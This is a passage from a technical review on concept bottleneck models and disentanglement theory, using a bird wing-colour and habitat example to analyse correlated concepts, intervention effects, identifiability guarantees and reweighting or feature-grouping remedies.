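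Here $\mathcal R_S$ is the average loss on the final task after the concepts in $S$ are set to their true values, and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the loss before any correction. A positive result means that the corrections increased the loss. Verghese and colleagues prove that this increase can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

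The conditions describe what information the representation contains, but not how the second stage responds when a user changes part of it. If shade distorts both the wing value and the unlabelled units, the second stage learns what those distorted values usually mean together. When a user corrects only the wing value, the second stage receives a combination that may never have appeared in training, and its answer can get worse.

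Verghese and colleagues looked for such cases on CUB using 80 different lists of 50 concepts, correcting each model's concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the average harm was slightly negative once all 50 concepts were correct, as intended. But 91.2% of the orders had at least one stage where the loss was higher than before any correction. Adding a penalty for corrections that raise the loss reduced this to 51.4%.

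Most of these setbacks were small. The largest increase in loss during a sequence of corrections averaged 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss and 0.0004 with the further penalty. The 91.2% counts sequences with any increase at all, so it does not mean that nine in ten would noticeably mislead a user. The result still matters because a user with 50 concepts to check will rarely correct them all.

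Verghese and colleagues add that, even when the list of concepts is complete, correcting only one of several correlated concepts can cause errors because it can produce a combination that was rare in training. A model that also updates the related concepts avoids some of these combinations, but its updates rely on the usual relation holding for the bird in question.

### When the usual relation does not hold

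For a dark-winged bird on land, that assumption is wrong. In the two-profile example, if the photograph gives the water-bird profile a weight of only 0.2, the probability of water is 0.26. When the user correctly confirms dark wings, the weight rises to 0.69 and the probability of water to 0.65, so the correction makes the model predict the wrong habitat. In Park's full model, a clear view of the field could limit this effect, because the probabilities within each profile also depend on the image.

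New kinds of object can also break the usual relation, as Jayaraman and colleagues warned. They compared standard attribute classifiers with their own, which separate unrelated attributes, and the results show what is lost by avoiding the correlations. They scored the classifiers by mean average precision, which is 1 when a classifier ranks every positive example above every negative one.

| Data | Familiar kinds: standard | Familiar kinds: separated | New kinds: standard | New kinds: separated |
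|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 0.237 | 0.265 | 0.184 | 0.211 |
| Animals | 0.669 | 0.648 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Everyday objects | 0.377 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.299 |

Separation improved results on new kinds in all three collections. On familiar kinds, it improved them for birds but worsened them slightly for animals and a lot for everyday objects, where the loss was almost three times the gain on new kinds. So correlations can be worth keeping if a system will be used only on familiar combinations. The separated classifiers also tended to fail on blurred images and very small objects, where the surrounding evidence would have helped. These were linear classifiers on hand-designed features, so the sizes of the gains and losses may differ for current networks.

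Their other objection, that users expect an attribute's name to match the image, holds even if the correlation never changes. But whether the name matches depends on how the user understands it. "Grey tail" can mean that the photograph shows a grey tail, or that the bird has one. If a branch hides the tail, the first claim is false, but the bird's grey wings are reasonable evidence for the second. The species-level labels on CUB mix the two meanings, since they mark birds as having features that their photographs don't show.

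In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues accept that using features from elsewhere in the image can make concept predictions accurate, but say that it makes explanations based on those predictions "vacuous". Suppose a model identifies an apple and gives "red fruit" as a reason, but its "red fruit" output depends on the fruit bowl. The user then can't learn from the stated reason whether the model detected red fruit. More accurate concept predictions would not fix this, because the explanation is meant to describe how the model reached its answer.

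"Vacuous" is a fair description of an output that would be the same whatever colour the tail was. It is too strong when the output depends mainly on the right feature and slightly on another, or when a user only wants to know whether the bird probably has a grey tail. Naveen Raman and Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote both this paper and the one that recommends using relations between concepts. The two positions are compatible if the model keeps what it detects of each concept separate from what it infers from other concepts.

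### Declared inference and silent substitution

A model makes a declared inference when it first predicts wing colour from the wing and then uses that prediction to estimate the habitat, in a later step that users can inspect. It makes a silent substitution when its "wing colour" output depends on the habitat. Both can give the same number for the same photograph, but only a declared inference lets users see what each piece of evidence contributed.

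The earlier example of shaded wings shows the practical difference when habitat is used as evidence for wing colour. The network identifies wing colour correctly 80% of the time, wing colour matches habitat in 90% of photographs, and a bird on land appears to have dark wings. The table gives the reported probability that the wings are dark, first where the training correlation holds and then in a new place where habitat and wing colour are unrelated.

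| How the model gets the probability | Same correlation as training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wing only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wing, then a declared habitat step | 0.31 | 0.80, with the step removed |
| Output that silently mixes wing and habitat | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Silent mixture, then a habitat step | 0.05 | 0.31, with the step removed |
| Correct probability | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The declared version is right in both places because someone can remove the habitat step when it no longer applies. The last method counts the habitat twice. This can happen when a network already mixes the concepts and a designer adds a step that relates them. Declaring a relation therefore works only if each reading that goes into it reflects only its own concept.

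How much this matters depends on the use.

Predicting one concept from another can work if the correlation between them stays the same. A system that sorts bird photographs from one lake may lose no accuracy by using the water to judge the wings. If the photographs start coming from somewhere else, the correlation may no longer hold, and a system that uses the water without reporting it gives no sign that anything is wrong.

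An explanation can include an inference from one concept to another, as long as the inference is stated. "The wing looked dark, but the bird is on land, where most birds have light wings" is an honest account of the 0.31. If what was seen and what was inferred were combined without saying so, the reader would learn only that the wings are probably light, as if the wing had looked that way.

**Correction** benefits from declared relations, as Park's results show, but users need to be able to overrule the values the model infers. They also need to see which values come from the image and which follow from their own corrections. If the model silently substitutes one concept for another, even a correct change to the wing value can have the wrong effect, as in the earlier example of a "dark wings" value that tracks water.

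Predicting one concept from another is least acceptable in an audit, because an auditor often wants to find the exceptions. Suppose an auditor is measuring the correlation between wing colour and habitat in a new set of photographs, and the true value is 0.8. With the silent mixture, every yes-or-no answer about the wings follows the habitat, so the measured correlation is 1 and the dark-winged birds on land disappear from the results. A declared habitat step has the same effect if the auditor sees only its final answer. The wing-only readings give a correlation of 0.48, which is too low because a fifth of them are wrong. But if the errors don't depend on habitat and the auditor knows the error rate, dividing 0.48 by 0.6 (the share of correct readings minus the share of wrong ones) recovers the true value.

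## Under what conditions does supervision guarantee that correlated concepts are separated?

A declared inference from habitat to wing colour is useful only if the reading of wing colour depends on the wing alone. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out which kinds of supervision would guarantee this if training went perfectly.

The theory is about generative models, which learn to produce images. It assumes that a set of factors $s$, such as wing colour and habitat, has some distribution $p^*(s)$ and fully determines the image, $x = g^*(s)$. The learned model has components $z$ with a distribution $p(z)$, a generator $g$ that turns components into an image, and an encoder $e$ that turns an image back into components. The model is trained to generate images with the same distribution as the real ones. This does not determine what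 each component represents, because a model can mix wing colour and habitat in its components and still produce the right images.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

Suppose that component 1 should stand for wing colour. Shu and colleagues require two things of it:

- Consistency: while component 1 stays fixed, the wing colour in the generated image never changes, whatever the other components do.
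- Restrictiveness: when only component 1 changes, nothing except the wing colour changes.

Write $z_I$ for the chosen component or group of components, $z_{\setminus I}$ for the rest, and $e^*$ for an ideal encoder that reads the true factors off any image. Consistency is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert e^*_I(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_I(g(z_I, z'_{\setminus I}))\bigr\rVert^2 = 0$$

Here the model draws $z_I$ once and the rest twice, both times from the distribution that goes with that $z_I$. For restrictiveness, the model draws the rest once and $z_I$ twice, and the ideal encoder reads the other factors:

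$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z'_I, z_{\setminus I}))\bigr\rVert^2 = 0$$

Both definitions also have versions for learned encoders, which are closer to concept predictors. An encoder is consistent if it gives the same wing output for two real photographs that share a wing colour but differ at random in everything else. A predictor that uses only the wing meets this condition even when wings and habitat are correlated.

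A component is restricted exactly when all the other components, taken as a group, are consistent. A group is consistent if each component in it is consistent. So if every component is consistent, every component is also restricted, and the factors are fully separated.

### What labels and pairs guarantee

Suppose a model learns to generate photographs together with their wing labels, using component 1 as the label. If training succeeds completely, the generated photographs and labels have the same joint distribution as the real ones. In the real data, the wing colour that the ideal encoder recovers from a photograph always equals the label. The same must hold for the generated data, so the wing colour in a generated photograph always equals component 1, and changing the other components can't alter it. Labels for a factor therefore guarantee consistency for that factor. By the same reasoning,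 the learned encoder's wing output equals the wing label on every real photograph that can occur.

Two other kinds of supervision give the same guarantee and require less labeling effort. One uses pairs of images that share the factor's value, without labeling the value itself. The other uses rankings, such as which of two objects is larger.

However, wing labels do not guarantee restrictiveness. Shu and colleagues prove this with a model that rotates a random point in a disc by a labelled angle. The disc looks the same after any rotation, so the generated data are correct, but changing the angle also moves the point. In a simpler example based on the 1,000 bird photographs, the model has a wing component that is dark half the time and an independent second component that picks the usual habitat for that wing colour 90% of the time.

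| Component 1 | Component 2 | Generated photograph | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark | usual habitat | dark wings, water | 45% |
| dark | unusual habitat | dark wings, land | 5% |
| light | usual habitat | light wings, land | 45% |
| light | unusual habitat | light wings, water | 5% |

Under this model, the photographs and wing labels occur in exactly the right proportions. But if component 1 changes from dark to light while component 2 stays at "usual", the bird moves from water to land. Habitat labels would rule this model out, because component 2 does not match them.

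For an encoder, this means that labels for one concept keep that concept's output from depending on other factors, but the unlabelled outputs can still depend on that concept. Labels for every factor make every component consistent, and therefore also restricted. Pairs of images that differ in only one factor guarantee restrictiveness for that factor, and a set of such pairs for each factor guarantees full separation.

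Shu and colleagues tested these predictions with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The supervised property usually scored highest, as predicted. But across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, a collection of generated images of a solid in a coloured room, consistency and restrictiveness tended to rise together, although the supervision did not target both. The researchers attribute this to the networks' own biases, and think it has led others to believe that labels for one factor are enough to separate it. The experiments provide little evidence about correlated concepts, because the factors vary independently in the standard versions of the image collections used.

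### Which assumptions hold for the bird photographs

The theory's most demanding assumption, listed in an appendix to the paper, is exact recoverability. The image must determine the value of every factor, so that $e(g(s)) = s$ with probability 1. A wing that is hidden, blurred or in deep shade breaks this assumption. The guarantee does not apply to the earlier example, where the network read 80% of wings correctly, and the best predictor there follows the habitat.

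The theory allows for unlabelled factors, such as the bird's pose or the light. Shu and colleagues collect them in one extra variable, and the results still hold as long as the labelled factors can be read from the picture. Shade is therefore harmless if it only darkens the picture, but not if it hides the wing colour.

The species-level labels on CUB satisfy recoverability because the species alone determines the wing colour assigned by vote. This is unhelpful, since the guarantee then covers the typical wing colour for the species rather than the colour of the wing in the picture.

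The next condition is that every combination that occurs can be reached from every other by changing one group of factors at a time, passing only through combinations that also occur. Shu and colleagues call this zig-zag connectedness. It holds in the original table of 450, 50, 50 and 450 photographs, since dark wings on water can become light wings on land by way of dark wings on land. The condition still holds if only one kind of mismatched bird occurs, but it fails if there are no mismatched birds.

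(The remaining conditions, on the continuity of the generator and encoder, matter mainly for factors such as size and make little difference to yes-or-no concepts.)

The guarantee from a full set of labels does not need connectedness, which is required only to extend restrictiveness from two groups of factors to both groups together, or to narrow consistency from two groups to the factors they share. The theorem therefore applies even when wings and habitat always agree, but in that case it guarantees almost nothing. A "dark wings" output that uses only the water still counts as consistent. Consistency is tested only by redrawing combinations that occur, and every photograph with dark wings shows water, so the output never varies among them.

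The guarantee is similarly incomplete when one cell is empty. If only light-winged birds on water are missing, the output described earlier, which is "dark" whenever the wing is dark or the bird is on water, counts as consistent, but it is wrong about the missing birds.

The problem also affects the score that Shu and colleagues use to measure consistency. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and compares how much an output varies among images that share a factor's value with how much it varies among all images. If an output uses only the habitat, and each concept is present in half the photographs, its consistency score for wings is the square of the correlation, $\varphi^2$. This is 0.64 at a correlation of 0.8, 0.96 at 0.98 and 1 at complete correlation. On a balanced test set, the same output would score 0.

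Finally, the theorem applies to models that match the full distribution of images and labels, whereas an ordinary concept predictor learns only to output labels. A similar claim holds for a classifier if the wing is always readable and the classifier is right about every photograph that could occur, but assuming this is close to assuming the result. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier got all its training examples right and still relied on a shortcut, although the true cue was always available. The theorem does not show how many mismatched photographs a classifier must be trained on to avoid such shortcuts.

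### Why a model with independent components mixes correlated factors

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) studied variational autoencoders, generative models that compress an image into a few components and rebuild it from them. The usual versions treat these components as independent, which is a further reason they can mix correlated factors.

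They prove that if the true factors are correlated, such a model can fit the data perfectly only if its components are entangled, meaning that they mix the factors. In a fully separated model, each factor would depend on its own component, so independent components would produce independent factors. In the bird example, the model would generate dark-winged birds on land as often as on water. Its distribution would therefore differ from the real one by at least the information the two concepts share, which is 0.531 bits per photograph at a correlation of 0.8. The model with the "usual habitat" component does not have this error, because its components are independent and it generates photographs in the right proportions.

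The proof concerns continuous factors, but the reasoning is the same. The result does not contradict the guarantee for labels, because Shu and colleagues allow the components to be correlated.

To see how much this matters in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. They imposed a correlation on two factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ by making combinations rarer the further they lay from a line on which the factors rise together. If $d = c_1 - \alpha c_2$ is the gap between a combination and that line, its probability in the training data is proportional to

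$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the two factors on the same scale. A small $\sigma$ keeps the images close to the line, which makes the correlation strong. The experiments used $\sigma$ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, as fractions of the factors' range, along with uncorrelated data.

They then trained decision trees to predict each factor from the components and recorded each component's importance. The entanglement score for two factors is the highest importance threshold at which they are still linked through shared components. The table gives the average score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

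| Images and correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

The effect is in the same direction in all three collections, but it is large for Shapes3D and much smaller for the other two. Models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data typically had one component for the two factors increasing together and another for deviations from that pattern. This is similar to the bird model with its "usual habitat" component.

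Standard disentanglement scores, averaged over all the factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation rose, so a good overall score could hide one badly mixed pair. One model could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. It seems to have encoded the information needed to tell the factors apart, though not in separate components.

### Repairs with a few labels or with pairs

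If two components together contain both factors, a small amount of supervision may be enough to separate the factors. Träuble and colleagues picked the two components most useful for predicting the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those components to the labels, and replaced the components with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 1,000 it was 0.15, and with 10,000 it was no lower. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the uncorrelated pairs.

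The paper does not specify how the 100 labelled images for the linear repair were chosen. If they were drawn evenly from all combinations, many of them would break the training correlation, and the repair would depend on examples that the original collection lacked. For a second version, which used a small neural network and 1,000 labels, the researchers drew the images from a distribution in which the factors were independent. That version lowered the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for size and viewing angle only from 0.37 to 0.26.

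The study shows that a few labels can repair a trained model, but it does not show that labels from equally correlated data would. Those labels might have worked for the linear version, because size and angle still varied a little around the main line, but a collection in which wings and habitat always agree has no such variation.

The other repair used no labels. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs of images that differed in one factor, using a method by Locatello and colleagues. The method estimates which component changed between the two images and averages the other components across the pair, so that the images share them. If the factor that changed was one of the two correlated factors, the researchers drew its values from those that normally occurred with the other factor's value. The pairs therefore had the same correlation as the rest of the data.

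Many of these models still separated the factors completely, no matter how strong the correlation was. Separation was measured by DCI, which is highest when each component helps predict only one factor. The results were similar for another 1,020 models, for which the researchers could set some factors directly when making the pairs.

Pairs can contain mismatched examples even when the correlation is preserved. Suppose someone makes pairs of bird photographs by keeping the habitat fixed and drawing each bird's wing colour according to how often colours occur in that habitat. At a correlation of 0.8, the two birds' wing colours differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of pairs, and each of those pairs contains exactly one mismatched bird. At a correlation of 0.98, only 2% of pairs differ, and at complete correlation none do.

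Factors with many values are easier in this respect. Two objects can differ slightly in size while both still fit the usual pattern, and Träuble and colleagues note that the differences in their pairs were typically very small. A yes-or-no concept doesn't allow such small changes. Pairs can't replace mismatched photographs, but they may be a good way to use them, since they show directly what stays the same when one concept changes.

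Suitable natural pairs are also hard to find. Neighbouring frames of a video may work, for example when a robot arm moves and the room stays still. Two photographs of the same pond usually differ in the bird, its pose and the light, as well as the wing colour. Shu and colleagues show that pairs with several differences can still help. If the pairs in one set differ in wing colour and pose, and those in another differ in wing colour and light, the two sets together guarantee restrictiveness for wing colour.

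### When every combination is possible

The unsupervised models in this study mixed correlated factors partly because they were designed to treat the components as independent. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with a weaker requirement, that the distribution's support be factorised. The support is the set of combinations with a probability above zero, and it is factorised if every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others, however rarely. The original bird table meets this requirement but would fail it if any cell were empty. Wang and Jordan had independently reached the same principle in 2021 from a causal definition of disentanglement.

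In training, the method takes a batch of images and looks at two components at a time. It lists every combination of the values they take in the batch, finds the combination furthest from any actual image in the batch, and adds that distance to the loss. If $Z_i$ is the set of values that component $i$ takes, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{(u,v)\in Z_i\times Z_j}\;\min_{x\in\text{batch}}\;\bigl\lVert (u,v)-(z_i(x),z_j(x))\bigr\rVert$$

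A second loss, for rebuilding the image, stops the model from reducing the penalty to zero by giving every image the same components.

Suppose a model has two components, one for wings and one for habitat, that each take the value 0 or 1, and a batch contains all four kinds of bird. If each component encodes its own concept, all four combinations of values occur, so the penalty is zero. If both components encode the habitat, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The combination (0, 1) is at a distance of 1 from the nearest image, so the penalty is 1.

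The penalty does not rule out every mixture, though. The components "wing colour" and "whether the habitat is usual for that wing colour" also fill all four combinations, so their penalty is zero too. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that unsupervised separation is impossible in general, and that their method still depends on the built-in tendencies of encoders and decoders. The penalty can also fall on the correct components when it is computed in batches. If wing colour and habitat agree in 99% of photographs, about half of all batches of 64 contain no mismatched bird, and the correct components are penalised in those batches.

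The penalty still helped in the experiments. The table gives DCI scores out of 100 on uncorrelated test images for an ordinary variational autoencoder, then for the same model with the penalty.

| Images | Uncorrelated training data | One correlated pair | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 70.7 → 91.2 | 71.6 → 80.9 | 38.0 → 63.5 |
| dSprites | 32.2 → 49.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 11.4 → 15.8 |
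| MPI3D | 25.6 → 32.8 | 20.5 → 28.4 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

The pairs in the middle column were correlated with σ = 0.1, more strongly than any in the main study by Träuble and colleagues. At that strength, combinations at opposite corners are possible in theory but about 10²² times less likely than combinations on the main line. The training images can't have included them, so the gains do not require the data to contain every combination. The scores are still far from complete separation, especially for the robot arm, and they fall sharply when many factors are correlated.

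### Bottleneck models and their final answers

None of these results covers the second stage of a bottleneck model, which turns concepts into a final answer. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which training identifies both stages, meaning that every model with the best possible fit has the right concepts, perhaps in a different order or under different names, and the right rule for combining them.

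The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the second stage gains nothing by hedging between lists of concepts that lead to different answers. Each fixed way of assigning concepts can be paired with each fixed rule for combining them. Under these assumptions, if no unintended pair gives the right answer on every combination of concepts in the training data, then training to the best possible fit must find the intended concepts and rule.

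This condition is hard to meet without concept labels. Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits, each from 0 to 4, is odd or even. If the model already has the correct rule, there are 64 unintended ways to assign the digits. If it must learn the rule too, there are about 100,000 unintended solutions.

Bortolotti and colleagues point out that a full set of concept labels rules out wrong concepts but does not determine the second stage. If two concepts are strongly correlated, the second stage can use either one, even when the first stage predicts both correctly. (The guarantee for the concepts also covers only the combinations that have labels, since the theory puts no limit on what a network does elsewhere.)

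A test of this on the digit task left one combination out of training. The training pairs were odd–odd, even–even and odd–even, and the new test pairs were even–odd. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Supervision besides the final answers | Familiar combinations | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second stage trained on true concepts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
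| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone were therefore not enough, even for a model that performed almost perfectly on familiar combinations. With both kinds of supervision, the answers were good, but the learned rule still scored only 0.69 on the new combination when given the true digits, and this score varied widely between runs.

The task was also easier than the bird example in one way, because the model processed each digit separately and could not use the first to recognise the second. A network that receives a whole photograph can use the lake to judge the wing, so the same labels would probably help it less.

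*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory for models that are given the correct rule in advance and learn concepts only from final answers. Its main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, a model that swaps them always gives the right answer, even if the training data contain every combination of pedestrians and lights. If the concepts were labeled directly, an example with a pedestrian at a green light would expose the swap.

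Restricting the network can make up for some of the missing labels. The review describes a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues for inputs with $k$ separate parts, such as $k$ digits, where the same network reads each part separately. If the rule's answer identifies the shared value whenever all the parts are equal, then a small error on the final answer implies a small error on the concepts. The sum of two bits meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 give different answers. Parity does not, because it is even in both cases. The guarantee weakens as $k$ grows, because the bound on the concept error shrinks only as the $k$-th root of the answer error. With two digits, cutting the answer error by a factor of 100 cuts the bound by a factor of 10.

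A few concept labels can also help. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), a model must work out two digits from their sum. A sum of 10 leaves nine possible pairs, and one labelled image of each digit is enough to identify the right pair, provided that the model matches new images to the right examples. This works because an image of a digit contains only that digit. A photograph of a dark-winged bird on water would be a poor example of either dark wings or water, because it could equally be an example of the other.

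Other recent work tries to separate concepts without labels. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) allows the concepts to depend on one another, but requires each to change the image in a distinct way. It then recovers the concepts up to their order and the scale of each. The requirement seems more plausible for a wing and a lake than for the colour and pattern of the same wing. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) generalizes such results in two theorems. It notes that weak supervision often permits much more general assumptions about how concepts produce the data, but leaves that extension to future work.

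## What can be done with the data already collected?

Someone who discovers that two labelled concepts are correlated often can't collect new photographs, but they can reweight the existing ones, restrict the features that each predictor may use, or ask a person which features are relevant. If the correlation is below 1, the examples that contain only one of the concepts can show which cue belongs to which concept, but it is difficult to get the network to learn from them. If the correlation is 1, there are no such examples, so a remedy has to add information that the labels don't contain.

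### Giving mismatched examples more weight

In the original bird data, each matched combination makes up 45% of the photographs and each mismatched one 5%. If every mistake on a mismatched photograph counts nine times, all four combinations have the same total weight, and habitat no longer helps predict wing colour. As explained earlier, the wing determines the answer if the network reads it correctly more often than the two labels agree. The labels agree 90% of the time in the original data but only half the time in the weighted data, so reading the wing correctly 80% of the time is now enough.

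The table shows the average loss of three predictors in the shaded-wing example, each with its best possible outputs.

| Predictor | Matched photographs | Mismatched photographs | Ordinary average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat only | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Wing and habitat | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Wing only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training favours the predictor that uses both cues. Weighted training instead favours the one that uses only the wing, which has a higher loss on matched photographs (0.50 rather than 0.10). *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) derives a similar trade-off for models with more parameters than examples, in which weights that reduce the error on the worst group increase it on the majority.

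Unequal weights also make the data less informative. The usual formula for the effective sample size, applied to 900 photographs with weight 1 and 100 with weight 9, gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(900+900)^2}{900+8100}=360$$

So the 1,000 photographs give about as precise an estimate of the loss as 360 equally weighted ones. When each concept is present in half of $n$ photographs, the formula simplifies to $n(1-\varphi^2)$. At a correlation of 0.98, the 1,000 photographs are equivalent to only about 40, and the ten mismatched photographs carry half of the total weight. Weighting can't help if there are no mismatched photographs, and it may only partly fix the problem if there are some, as in Heidemann and colleagues' shape scenes.

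### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training sets the weights automatically. It divides the examples into groups, here the four combinations of wing colour and habitat, and minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In the table above, the worst-group loss is 2.30 for habitat alone, 1.67 for both cues and 0.50 for the wing alone, so this method selects the wing-only predictor, as ninefold weighting does. Concept labels make it easy to form the groups for one pair of concepts, but 112 concepts have $2^{112}$ possible combinations, nearly all of them absent from the data.

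Both methods can lose their effect in large networks. Once a network fits every photograph confidently, hardly any loss remains for the weights to multiply, and no group stands out as the worst. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights made a difference early in training but less and less as networks learned to separate all the training examples. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not restore it. *Importance Tempering* (2022) cites later studies that also found little or no benefit in networks trained to convergence.

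Weighting works best when something stops the network from fitting the training data completely. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports worst-group errors of 25.6% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and 26.6% on Waterbirds for weighted models too small to fit every example. Without weights, models of every size did about as badly as guessing, or worse, on the worst group.

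Sometimes longer training is enough. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a study of audio and video generation, simulated training for 400 to 6,000 steps with different correlations between the right cue and a misleading one. At correlations up to 0.95, more training moved the model towards the right cue without any weighting. At a correlation of 1, more training made the model rely more on the misleading cue. Even when the correlation is imperfect, improvement isn't guaranteed, because Puli and colleagues' linear classifier could fit the exceptions to the correlation by memorising noise.

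### Selecting features by comparing similar objects

Mismatched examples can also show which features to use. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues pointed out in *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009) that a "wheel" classifier trained on cars, buses and trains may learn "metallic" instead, then fail on a wooden carriage. They therefore chose features by comparing cars with visible wheels to cars without, since both are metallic and metal doesn't help tell them apart.

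"Describing Objects by their Attributes" represents each image with 9,751 numbers for colour, texture, edges and local patterns. For each kind of object, it fits a classifier to detect wheels, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and keeps the features most useful for that kind. It then pools the selected features and uses them to train one "wheel" classifier on all the objects.

The labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in the training collection but 0.17 in a second collection with different kinds of object. When Farhadi and colleagues tested the two classifiers on the second collection, the classifiers' outputs had a correlation of 0.56 with all the features and 0.28 with the selected ones. The lower figure is much closer to the 0.17 between the labels, although noisier predictions would also lower the correlation.

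The method needs labels that vary within each kind of object, so it can't be used with the species-level labels on CUB. Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues, in *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, point out that each comparison uses only the examples of one kind, so chance correlations can distort it, and that the method fails if wheels and metal also vary together within each kind.

### Grouping concepts by meaning

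Jayaraman and colleagues used a different source of information, a list of which attributes are related in meaning. On CUB, for example, all the belly colours form one group and all the beak shapes another. They trained linear classifiers for all the attributes together by minimising

$$L(W)+\lambda\sum_d\sum_l\bigl\lVert w_d^{S_l}\bigr\rVert_2$$

$L(W)$ is the classification loss for all the attributes, and $w_d^{S_l}$ lists the weights that the attributes in group $S_l$ give to image feature $d$. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

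Suppose two attributes in the same group each need one feature with a weight of 1. If they use the same feature, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, and if they use different ones, it is 2. The penalty therefore encourages related attributes to share features. For attributes in different groups, the penalty is 2 whether or not they share a feature.

In Jayaraman and colleagues' formula, the loss and the penalty are both sums over the groups, so minimising the total is the same as solving a separate problem for each group. With the same $\lambda$, removing "brown" and all the other colours from the list would not change the "furry" classifier. This contradicts their description of the groups as competing for features, which they say pushes "brown" and "furry" to use different ones even if they always occur together.

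Any separation must come from sharing features within groups. "Brown" shares features with "red" and "yellow", whose labels may have little to do with fur, so the shared features are likely to describe colour. Likewise, "furry" shares features with other textures. The extra information comes from both the grouping and the labels of the other attributes in each group.

The results are consistent with this explanation. The table adds the other tested methods to the earlier comparison on new kinds of object, again in mean average precision.

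| Method | Birds (CUB) | Animals | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.184 | 0.537 | 0.273 |
| Feature selection of Farhadi and colleagues | 0.191 | not applicable | 0.273 |
| Each attribute in its own group | 0.178 | 0.527 | 0.271 |
| All attributes in one group | 0.178 | 0.538 | 0.260 |
| Groups based on meaning | 0.211 | 0.550 | 0.299 |

The tests used 100 new bird species, ten new kinds of animal and 12 new kinds of object. The animal data had 85 attributes in nine groups, and the object data had 25 attributes in three groups. Putting each attribute in its own group, which should give the most competition, worked slightly worse than standard training on all three datasets.

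Groups based on meaning also helped with unusual members of familiar kinds, which lack their kind's typical attributes. Precision on these rose from 0.271 to 0.296 for birds and from 0.285 to 0.332 for everyday objects. When the researchers used the attributes to recognise new kinds from descriptions alone, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 30.6% for animals and from 9.7% to 10.7% for birds, but fell slightly for everyday objects, from 20.1% to 19.4%.

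These gains required some extra data, because Jayaraman and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for every method using held-out images of new kinds. The correlations in these labelled images could differ from those in training.

### Marking where a concept is

For the bird images, Jayaraman and colleagues also computed the features at the marked positions of body parts. Unlike concept labels, these marks show where each part is. A "dark wings" predictor that receives only the pixels of the marked wing can't use the lake in the background, even if wing color and habitat are perfectly correlated in the photographs.

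The restriction has to apply to the input image. In a deep network, the activations at the wing's position usually combine information from a large part of the image, so selecting them after several layers could still let the system use information about the lake. The system also needs a way to find wings in new photographs, such as a detector trained on the same marks.

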